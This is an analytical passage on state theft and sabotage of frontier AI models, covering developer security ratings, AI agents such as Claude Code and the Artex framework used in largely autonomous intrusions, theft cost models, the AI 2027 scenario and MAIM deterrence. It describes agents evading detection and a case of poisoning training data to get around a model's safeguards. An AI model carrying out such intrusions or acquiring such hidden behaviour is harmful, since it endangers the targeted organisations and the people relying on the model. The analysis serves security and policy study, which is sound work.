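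An intelligence service might also decide not to steal a model because of what it learns. If a developer's emails showed that its next model was a disappointment, or that it planned to publish the weights, stealing the weights would hardly be worth the risk. A state might therefore spy on a developer for years without ever trying to take a model.

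## Whether AI developers could keep a top state unit out

OpenAI and Anthropic probably couldn't keep a top state unit away from their model weights today, and Anthropic has admitted this about its own defences. Stronger protection is possible but would slow their research. AI tools have also made ordinary break-ins much easier, so developers may have to worry about many more attackers than a few elite services.

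### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. Reuters covered the claim in *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, published by Daily Sabah, but could not verify it.

Gupta quotes two former officials in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and now heads research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has studied the companies' security and said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required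 to".

The Straits Times reports that Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's systems. Anthropic also said it limits what it publishes about its security controls to make them harder to exploit. RAND did not return Reuters' messages. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of the article, reports that OpenAI called the security of its models a core priority and said it had many layers of protection, which use AI. Neither company claimed a higher level in the replies that the press carried.

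Anthropic's objection is fair. Reviewers without access have to rely on interviews, public statements and inference, so they could miss both defences and weaknesses, which makes the exact rating uncertain. But the main finding doesn't depend on RAND. According to Gupta, Anthropic acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. It also said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the level required.

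A developer would need SL4, well above SL3, to stop the standard operations (OC4) that leading states run routinely. If the ratings are right, a state could threaten OpenAI or Anthropic without using one of its rare top-priority operations. Gupta also writes that both companies' protections can deter cybercriminals, which is generous to a company rated just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders.

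### What the developers' own rules promise

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the protections a model needs as it becomes more dangerous. The companies revise them often, so the date of each version matters.

In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a security standard meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many organisations at once. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic. The August 2026 risk report lists essentially the same two gaps.

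Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework used RAND's security levels. It recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, and SL4 only for a model that could fully automate AI research. By that standard, a model could be very useful to a hacking unit and still have security meant to stop lone professionals. OpenAI's April 2025 framework listed types of security controls for its riskier models but did not tie them to a RAND level, so it is harder to tell which attackers OpenAI expected to stop.

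None of these versions promised to keep out a top state unit.

### What SL4 and SL5 would add

According to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, moving up the scale requires cutting systems off from outside networks, tightly controlling supply chains and limiting what employees can access. Rosen said these measures would slow the work and have real economic costs. The table describes the main measures in general terms. The explanations in the last column are mostly inferences from how AI research works.

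| Measure | What it makes harder | Why it slows research |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated systems | Reaching the weights from outside, or sending them out | Researchers can't freely install software, connect new tools or work from home |
| Vetted staff with narrow access | Bribing, blackmailing or planting an employee | Hiring takes longer, some foreign researchers can't get clearance, and fewer people can experiment on the best model |
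| Controlled supply chains | Tampering with chips or software before the developer receives them | Someone has to check each component, so new chips and free software arrive later |
| Government help | Attacks that only intelligence agencies know about | Clearances, inspections and secret briefings take time, and few staff can attend them |

SL5 requires more of each. A developer at that level has to assume that any commercial product may have flaws the attackers know about.

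Models that customers are already using are the hardest to isolate. A developer can keep an unreleased model on machines with no outside connection, but a model with millions of customers has to receive their requests and send answers. RAND suggested special hardware that would hold the weights and let only the answers out.

Suppose better security slowed a developer's progress by 10% while its rivals continued at full speed. The developer would lose about 1.2 months of its lead every year. If a theft would wipe out a four-month lead, the slowdown would be worth it only if it prevented a theft that had at least a 30% chance of happening each year. If the slowdown were 30%, the chance would have to be at least 90%.

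This calculation covers only the developer's lead over its rivals, not the harm to everyone else if a state misuses the stolen model. A company has little commercial reason to pay to prevent that harm, so Neuberger's view that the companies should be required to do more is reasonable, even if they have judged their own interests correctly.

Rosen also thinks developers need the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. The government may struggle to help. CISA, its civilian cyber-defence agency, has lost staff to job cuts and has had no Senate-confirmed leader for almost two years, The Straits Times reports. It has also been busy with break-ins at other federal agencies, many of them by hackers using AI.

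### The case Anthropic reported in November 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic announced the case that November and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

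Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* reports that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in the attack, and that people stepped in only for a few high-level decisions. The Chinese embassy called the attribution to Chinese hackers "unfounded speculation". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, praised Anthropic for its transparency but asked how it had identified the group and which organisations the group had attacked.

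The 80% to 90% figure measures Claude's share of the labour, not its skill. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle carry out five to ten times as much. A standard state team of 100 could then match the output of 500 to 1,000 people, and RAND describes an OC5 operation as having 1,000. But such an operation also has unpublished expertise and access built up over decades, which adding ordinary agents would not supply. AI therefore makes team size a worse guide to what a team can do.

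Specialists drew different lessons from the case. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), Jason Van der Schyff of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute credits the operators' know-how rather than an unusually powerful model. Associated Press' *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China* (2025) quotes Adam Arellano of the software company Harness, who expected such automation to appeal to smaller groups and lone hackers, a view that the events of 2026 mostly support.

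### Artex and the American agencies

In July 2026 a programmer using the name Autumn-27 published Artex, a free tool for penetration testing, in which an organisation lets testers attack its systems to find weaknesses. The user sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). By November Microsoft had seen several state groups using it, including Salt Typhoon and two North Korean groups.

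Artex has no AI model of its own and can work with several companies' models. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Artex's developer withdrew the code in October because it was being misused, but copies still circulate. CrowdStrike found that a Chinese-linked group it calls Vapor Panda used Artex to target more than 200 organisations in under a fortnight, including American semiconductor companies. It confirmed that the group broke into and was active inside nine of them, less than 5% of the targets, though CrowdStrike may not have seen every success.

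Vapor Panda mainly used a model from DeepSeek, and Artex's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens during one intrusion. That many tokens would cost about $17 at the rate AISI estimated for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its own tests, or about $1,200 at the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Both figures are rough because the mix of tokens may differ, but they are well within the $10,000 budget RAND gives a lone professional.

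On 4 December the *New York Times* reported that hackers linked to China were likely behind several recent breaches of American government networks. According to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), officials were "quite confident" that such hackers had broken into a system that the CIA and other spy agencies use to analyse public information. The *Times* also linked the AI tool Artex to suspected intrusions at the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department.

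The public evidence for this is limited. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI's 13 November alert about Artex did not connect the tool to those breaches or attribute them to China. Investigators have not established whether the hackers got anything particularly sensitive. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that it is also unclear whether the intrusions differed from earlier opportunistic probing, although officials and specialists thought it unusual to see so many at once. China denies involvement.

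The CIA incident was less impressive than it sounds. The system held no classified information, and a US official told the Associated Press that the problem had been resolved. This fits the view that isolation protects the most valuable systems, but it is weak support because the government would probably not announce a breach of a classified network.

Other cases suggest that AI agents can carry out much of an attack by themselves. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed a nearly autonomous attack in July 2026, according to *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, a blog post by the security firm Tenable. Over about four days, agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records.

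AISI's tests support the same conclusion. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

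If free models stayed four to seven months behind, as they have recently, they would have reached that level between August and November 2026, though this jump may take them longer to match.

### Elite skill or cheaper ordinary attacks

Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that AI tools are making ordinary attacks easier to carry out. According to CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the new tools let hackers work faster, attack more organisations and try more ways into each one, but do not change their techniques or the flaws they target. Britain's NCSC also concluded that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

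The people using the tools also seem less skilled than a top state unit. The FBI thinks Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). CrowdStrike thinks one person in China probably used Artex to carry out a series of attacks on South Korean financial institutions, which would once have suggested a criminal syndicate or a state.

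Even groups linked to states have used the tools clumsily. Microsoft describes a run in which a Chinese group, Storm-0940, made more than 151,000 failed attempts to sign in, at up to 2,900 a minute. A frontier developer with competent monitoring ought to spot an attack like that almost immediately. The SVR was far more patient in the SolarWinds operation.

But noticing an attack isn't enough if it is over in minutes. In another case that Microsoft reported, an AI agent needed five minutes to get from searching public code for exposed passwords and keys to taking data from a company's cloud account. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems observes that an alert can arrive in seconds, while deciding to switch off a working system takes an hour.

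An attacker who moves fast can steal a description of a training method or an executive's email before anyone reacts. But copying out a model's weights can take days or weeks, so the attacker has to stay unnoticed, and today's AI tools are bad at that. For now, these tools probably threaten algorithmic insights and strategic information more than weights.

Roth also argues that cheap agents remove the protection that obscure systems used to have. Skilled hackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on the most valuable targets and left obscure systems alone. Agents can examine every forgotten website and old account. The Russian hackers who read Microsoft executives' email got in through an old test account. A large AI developer probably has similar accounts, and many more attackers can now look for them.

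Some attacks show signs of more than ordinary skill. Google found that attackers used 22 zero-days in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Google also found a server where an AI system turned newly published fixes into attacks and launched them without human involvement. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers may have used Cairn, a tool similar to Artex, to discover a zero-day while breaking into universities in Asia.

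These findings are suggestive but don't yet show elite ability. One month's count can be unusual, and the rise doesn't show that AI found the flaws. The server looked for flaws that the software's makers had already fixed, which is easier than finding unknown ones. The Amazon case would matter more if someone confirmed it, because a supply of zero-days is one of the clearest advantages of a top state unit.

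Skilled hackers can benefit from AI as well. In September 2026, Anthropic described a team resembling Midnight Blizzard that used Claude to help its malware escape detection. This suggests that the Artex attacks are noisy partly because of the people running them. If AI extends the reach of weaker groups but also does the work of extra staff for stronger ones, the best units could stay well ahead.

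Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report and thinks the tools will become stealthier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Even if that happens, a lone hacker with good software still won't be able to carry out attacks that depend on people or physical force, such as breaking into a building or getting a spy hired by a developer.

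### What the same tools give defenders

A developer can use tools like Artex for their original purpose, which is to attack its own systems before anyone else does. It is better placed to do this than most organisations because it gets the strongest models first and has plenty of computing power. Forgotten accounts and unpatched software are mostly easy to fix once somebody finds them.

Defenders can also exploit the tools' clumsiness. The NCSC advises organisations to place decoys where no legitimate user would go, to get early warning and waste an agent's time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The NCSC expects AI to become the best defence against such attacks eventually, but thinks defensive programmes will take time to mature.

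AI creates extra work for defenders as well. After the makers of PHP, a common programming language for websites, fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs for those flaws appeared online. None of them worked, but security teams had to check each one. Developers may also hesitate to let an AI system cut off servers without human approval, because a false alarm could stop a training run or service to millions of customers. CISA suggests deciding in advance who may take each emergency step, which would shorten the delay that Roth describes.

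Roth proposes removing every feature, connection and outside supplier that people don't need, so that attackers have less to examine. This would help against elite units as well as amateurs, since both look for a weak point to start from. It would also annoy researchers, who like to try new software and connect it to other systems, and it has much the same drawback as the isolation required at SL4.

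## How competition between states would change the effort

Several states could probably get past OpenAI's and Anthropic's current defences, so how hard they try depends largely on what they expect to gain and lose.

### A simple model of the choice

A theft is worth attempting if:

p × G > C + e × L

Here p is the chance of success, and G is the gain beyond what the state could get openly from free models, published research and its own developers. C is the cost of the operation, e is the chance of exposure, and L is the resulting penalty, such as sanctions or a counterattack.

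The table applies this to a standard operation (OC4) and a top-priority one (OC5). The costs are RAND's budget ceilings, and all the other figures are invented. A small lead means the rival is a few months ahead, and a large lead means about a year. When the lead is large, a stolen model is worth more, but the rival also guards its models better and would punish a theft more severely.

| | Small lead, standard operation | Small lead, top-priority operation | Large lead, standard operation | Large lead, top-priority operation |
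|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 50% | 5% | 40% |
| Gain if it succeeds | $500 million | $500 million | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected gain | $50 million | $250 million | $250 million | $2 billion |
| Cost of the operation | $10 million | $1 billion | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Expected penalty (30% chance of exposure) | $30 million | $30 million | $150 million | $150 million |
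| Net value | $10 million | −$780 million | $90 million | $850 million |

When the lead is small, only the standard operation is worth attempting, and only barely. The top-priority operation becomes the state's best choice when the lead is large, even though its chance of success has fallen. As the lead widens, a developer can therefore face a much stronger attacker as well as more frequent attacks. If the chances of success stayed at their small-lead values, the top-priority operation would become the better choice once the gain exceeded about $2.5 billion.

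A positive result doesn't by itself justify a top-priority operation, because even a leading state can run only a handful of them. The state would have to value an AI developer above its other targets, such as a rival's war plans. Governments also don't assign dollar values to most of these factors, and they misjudge them. The model is more useful for working out whether a change makes an operation more or less attractive than for predicting what a government will do.

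### Pressures towards more theft

A widening lead raises G because the state's own models and open-weight models fall further behind the best. Estimates of the current American lead differ. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites experts who think Chinese AI is 7 to 10 months behind. Open-weight models have recently lagged by less, four months on average.

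Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop the evasion of export controls and the distillation of American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy because it competes with the Chinese developers the policy would hold back. If the policy worked, it would give China a stronger reason to steal, because the lead would be larger and Chinese companies would have lost a cheaper way to reduce it. A government that adopts the policy should therefore expect to need better security at the same time.

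Limits on chip exports reduce what a country's own developers can achieve, which makes stealing a model more attractive, but they also reduce what the country can do with a stolen model. Suppose a stolen model would be worth $10 billion to a country with plenty of chips, and its own developers can build one worth $5 billion. The theft would gain the country $5 billion. If export limits cut the value of the domestic model to $3 billion, but the country still has enough chips to get 90% of the stolen model's value, the gain from theft rises to $6 billion. If it can get only 60%, the gain falls to $3 billion.

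A hacking unit needs about a thousand chips, while a company that wants to serve a hundred million customers needs far more. Export limits on chips therefore probably strengthen intelligence services' motive to steal models more than industry's.

There is little direct evidence that chip limits have led to more theft. The Washington Times (2026) covers American chip restrictions alongside CrowdStrike's claims about Chinese theft of AI, and quotes CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers as saying that China runs cyberespionage "as industrial policy". This is a plausible account of the motive, but testing it would require comparable counts of attacks before and after each round of restrictions. TechInformed reports CrowdStrike's finding that technology companies suffered 20% of the hands-on intrusions it observed in the first quarter of 2026, but one quarter's share is not enough to show whether the restrictions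 changed anything.

When developers publish less, a foreign state can learn less from public sources, so G rises. A Cipher Brief article describes the theft of unreleased models that developers use internally as the real danger to American interests. But secrecy also makes theft harder, because fewer people know the methods and a foreign service may not know that a model exists. A state facing a more secretive rival would probably first spend more on finding out what the rival has.

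A stolen model is more valuable if it can speed up AI research, because the thief can use it to make further progress. Suppose two countries start level, and one gets a model that triples its research speed. After four months it has done twelve months' work at the old pace while the other has done four, so it is eight months ahead. If the second country steals the model at the start but has only enough chips to work at half the leader's speed, it does six months' work in that time and ends up six months behind instead of eight.

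The most powerful pressure is probably the belief that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the extreme case a "strategic monopoly", in which one state's AI overturns the nuclear balance and leaves its rivals at its mercy. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.)

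This belief can affect a government's decision even if it is tentative or wrong. If a government saw a 5% chance that a rival's AGI would cost it $1 trillion, and thought that stealing the model would remove a tenth of that danger, the theft would be worth $5 billion to it. That is the same gain that justified a top-priority operation in the table.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises the idea of a runaway leader in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objects to the assumption that the leading AI quickly gains "godlike economic and destructive powers". If other countries' defences improve at the same time, a country in second place is at less of a disadvantage and has less to gain from theft.

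It is hard to tell from outside what Chinese leaders believe about this. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* describes how Chinese-language writers received one well-known scenario of this kind. Some treated it as a serious forecast, while others called it alarmist or read it as science fiction. Few people read any of these pieces. The coverage is weak evidence of the government's view, because a president bases decisions on secret briefings rather than blog posts.

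### Pressures towards restraint

If a state is only slightly behind, stealing a model's weights gains it little that it wouldn't soon have anyway. Strong domestic laboratories reduce the value of stolen weights for the same reason, but they increase the value of stolen methods, because good engineers can put a rival's technique to use quickly. A country like China may therefore have less reason to steal a whole model than its rivals fear, and more reason to keep collecting algorithmic insights.

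Having few chips also lowers the gain, though much less for a hacking unit than for a company.

Fear of retaliation affects both e and L. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) says that states risk diplomatic damage and reprisals if they are caught attacking American companies. States also have a limited supply of zero-days and may not want to use them on a lesser target. Fear of retaliation is a weak restraint if the victim can't prove who attacked it, or if its government has done little to punish such thefts. Prosecutors have charged Chinese hackers many times, but most of them are out of reach in China.

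The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, which gives each government a reason to avoid serious theft, since getting caught could damage the talks. Talks might also weaken the belief that the race will have only one winner. But negotiators want to know how far ahead the other side is, so talks could increase spying on developers' plans even if they reduced theft of models.

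In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, but it dated the start of the fall to mid-2014, before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. A similar agreement on AI might also be broken, and it would leave a large gap because either side could say that it wanted a model for military rather than commercial reasons.

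### The theft in AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published AI 2027, a detailed fictional scenario of the next few years. It includes the best-known description of how competition might lead China to steal a model.

In the story, the leading American company is "OpenBrain" and the leading Chinese company is "DeepCent". In early 2026 OpenBrain has a model, Agent-1, that speeds up the company's algorithmic progress by 50%. By the middle of that year China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind. China's leader then commits fully to AI. He starts to merge the country's AI research into one national effort and sends most new chips to a guarded zone beside a nuclear power station.

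In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies already steal algorithmic secrets regularly. Model weights are harder to steal, and the intelligence services expect to succeed perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and improve its security. They must choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, which OpenBrain may by then guard too well.

In the scenario, Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, adding 200% to the normal speed, while the early Agent-1 added 50%. Agent-2 therefore adds four times as much, and by this estimate a thief with a single chance should wait for it unless the chance of success will fall by more than three-quarters. Waiting also gives up months of use, so a somewhat smaller fall would be enough to justify stealing Agent-1.

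In February 2027 the Chinese government orders the theft of Agent-2. The theft succeeds, but OpenBrain detects it almost at once. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team and authorises retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent. These do little immediate damage because China has already isolated its main data centres. Russia also tries to steal the model, but fails because it started too late and has spies in the wrong places.

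The theft helps China less than one might expect. By August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain but works at only half its pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. DeepCent's AI makes its research 10 times as fast, compared with 25 times for OpenBrain. Some Chinese officials suggest stealing a newer model. Others want action against Taiwan, which makes most American AI chips. China also raises the idea of an arms-control treaty, but American diplomats reject it.

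AI 2027 presents its scenario as a best guess rather than a firm prediction. Its writers thought their account of 2025 and 2026 was much better grounded than what followed, and that progress in 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. Their median dates for AI that can do all of a top engineer's coding ranged from 2028 to 2030, later than in the scenario.

### The numbers behind it

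Romeo Dean, one of the five, explained the scenario's security assumptions in a separate paper, *Security Forecast* (2025), which adapts RAND's security levels into one standard for model weights and another for secrets. A company reaches a level for weights if it has a 95% chance of preventing the attacker matched to that level from stealing them within two months. It reaches a level for secrets if it can keep that attacker from getting more than a tenth of the most valuable 10 kilobytes of the last month's research.

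| Forecast for | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's security level for weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain's security level for secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepCent's security level for weights | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain staff who can see key secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, staff who leak to China | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

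Dean thought competition would make both sides take security seriously. American companies would want to protect their lead, while China would mainly fear American sabotage. China would reach the higher security levels first because it had moved its research to one closely guarded place.

The forecast relies partly on polls of people at AI security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030. In January 2025, ten people gave an average 47% chance that the US government would learn within a month if such a theft happened in 2027. The groups were small and already cared about the subject, so the polls are better evidence of what specialists feared than of how likely a theft is.

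Dean starts by assuming that about 0.5% of the staff with access to key secrets leak them, which he thinks is roughly the rate among the thousand most important people in the Manhattan Project. If each person independently had that chance of being a spy, a team of 200 would have a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a team of 100 would have a 39% chance. His forecast of no spies by December 2027 therefore depends on effective vetting and surveillance as well as on having fewer people. Dean's text is also less optimistic than his table, since it puts level 5 for secrets in 2028.

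### Criticism, and events since

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts worse security, fiercer competition and a more formidable China. It also argues against treating one American company as the clear leader, because the real companies are close together. If three companies have nearly equal models, a state that wants to steal one needs to get into only one company, and it can choose the worst defended.

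AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* partly answers this with a story in which OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of its American competitors. In that story, China still lags by more than six months and steals Agent-2. The same organisation wrote both stories, so the second is a variation on its view rather than independent support for it.

The idea that China would succeed only once is also doubtful. It assumes that the victim would quickly limit how fast data can leave its data centres, but compressing the model files would make such limits much less effective. On the other hand, the scenario gives distillation a small role, while real Chinese companies seem to have used it heavily, which would reduce their need to steal weights.

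So far the security forecast looks fairly accurate. Dean expected the leading American company to reach level 3 security for its model weights by December 2026, which is close to the rating that reviewers reportedly gave OpenAI and Anthropic that month. His scale isn't identical to RAND's, so the match is approximate. The assumed six-month gap between the countries is also within the range of recent estimates.

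The politics have differed more from the story. There is no public sign that China has merged its AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven of them of separate campaigns to copy or resell American models, which suggests that they still work independently. The American and Chinese governments have also announced talks, whereas in the story American diplomats refuse to negotiate even in August 2027. If the real Chinese government is less committed to the race than the fictional one, it also has less motive to steal.

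The story sets the theft in February 2027, so the lack of a confirmed case by December 2026 doesn't count against it.

### From copying to sabotage

A state that can't catch up by stealing may try to slow its rival down instead. Sabotage doesn't require chips, engineers or a use for stolen technology. It also becomes more attractive as the rival gets further ahead, especially if the lagging state fears it will soon be too late to act. An intruder with hidden access to a developer's systems might use it to steal or to sabotage, so a developer that finds one may not be able to tell which was intended.

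Hendrycks and colleagues build a theory of deterrence on this possibility. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state watches its rivals' AI projects. If a project seems close to giving one state a strategic monopoly, the others disrupt it, first by secretly interfering with its training runs and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. Since every state expects this, none attempts to gain a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already in roughly this situation.

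If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, state hacking units need access to AI developers both to find out how far along a rival is and to be ready to stop it. They need that access long before a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues consider preparing cyberattacks on data centres a well-defined technical task, but they think it is much harder to watch rival projects, agree on what would justify an attack and make one's intentions clear. They also recommend that states give each other some view into their data centres, which could reduce the need to spy.

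Better security could weaken the deterrence that the theory relies on. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could slow both sides down, but questions how vulnerable a large state-backed project would be. If such projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, the threat would depend on missiles alone, which the paper calls "dangerously unstable". The measures that keep thieves out of a data centre would also keep out many saboteurs, so a developer that reached SL5 might reduce the risk of theft but increase the risk of a military attack.

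A second problem, suggested by Dean's forecast, is that the leading state could use sabotage to stay ahead, which is nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues want it for. Dean expected sabotage to have little effect before 2027. By December 2027, he expected American hacking to slow DeepCent's research by 40% and Chinese hacking to slow OpenBrain's by only 5%, because the Americans would have much better AI to attack with. Over a year, a developer slowed by 40% would lose almost five months of progress, and one slowed by 5% would lose about 18 days. On these figures, a lagging state would gain far more from one successful theft than from a year of sabotage.

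The sabotage figures are rough guesses, and they are inconsistent. Dean estimates in a footnote that China would slow American research in August 2027 from about 28 times the normal speed to 25, a loss of 10%, but his table gives 3%. The figures also cover only cyberattacks. A lagging state could also bribe staff, cut a data centre's power or bomb the data centre, though bombing it could start a war.

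States might also tamper with a rival's model. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which gives it hidden behaviour that serves the attacker. In one of their examples, Chinese spies corrupt an American programming assistant so that it writes software with subtle flaws they can exploit. Such an attack becomes more rewarding as the rival does better, because a leading model has more users. The attacker needs hardly any chips of its own, since the victim runs the model.

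Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to attempt such attacks because they have the motive, the resources and a record of attacking nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. They rate insiders and terrorists as moderately likely, and largely dismiss criminals because they would make little money from it. The ranking is based on their judgement rather than a count of cases. Their main real example is a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who acted alone and without a state's help. He planted text in public code that DeepSeek used for training, and could then get around the model's safeguards.

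Banerjee and Aarne also say that attacks meant to make models worse are unlikely at present. States have mostly sabotaged weapons programmes and essential services, and in June 2026 the two thought AI was not yet central to weapons and the United States and China were not yet in an urgent race to AGI. They expect this to change. For now, a foreign hacking unit inside an AI developer is more likely to be there to steal information or monitor the developer than to sabotage its models.

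### A past race: Soviet atomic espionage

The Soviet Union's theft of American atomic secrets is the obvious historical comparison. Soviet intelligence had a British report on whether a bomb was feasible by autumn 1941, and Stalin approved a small research programme within the next two years. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, then passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

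The timing of Soviet atomic espionage only partly supports the idea that a race makes states steal. The Soviet Union stole the most important secrets during the Second World War, when it was allied with the United States and its own bomb programme was still small. Stalin made the bomb a top priority in August 1945, after the United States had used it on Hiroshima. By the end of that year, two defections had led Soviet intelligence to suspend much of its spying in the United States. The American success affected the Soviet effort to build a bomb more than it affected Soviet espionage.

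Under the model, the early espionage was worthwhile despite the uncertain gain because it required few resources. Fuchs and Hall both volunteered out of political conviction. Similarly, a state would probably take easy opportunities to spy on AI developers well before it believes in a race to AGI. That belief matters more to whether the state will fund an expensive operation and make full use of the results.

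The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without its spies, which would mean espionage saved it roughly two to three years. It had excellent physicists but still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. A shortage of uranium, which stolen documents could not make up for, held the programme back for years.

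In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviets tested one the next month. If a government underestimates how much its rival has stolen, it can easily expect its lead to last longer than it will.

The comparison with bomb designs works best for algorithmic insights. A training method, like a bomb design, is useful only to a country with the necessary materials and skilled people. Stolen weights are more like a finished bomb, because the training is already done. A thief with enough chips could use them within days or weeks, so the time saved might be a much larger share of the gap.

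A stolen model also loses its value faster than a stolen bomb design. The American bomb design of 1945 was still worth copying in 1949. Soviet scientists were already developing a better one, which they tested in 1951, but they used the American design first because they knew it worked. A four-year-old model would be worth almost nothing to a leading developer.

The methods also differ. People with authorized access took atomic secrets out of Los Alamos, and no hacking units existed then to steal them remotely. The case is therefore better evidence of the danger from insiders than of the danger from top state hacking units.

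Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project also shows how long a successful theft can stay hidden. Fuchs passed on the bomb design in 1945, and Britain arrested him in February 1950, after the Soviet test. The public didn't learn about Hall until the 1990s.
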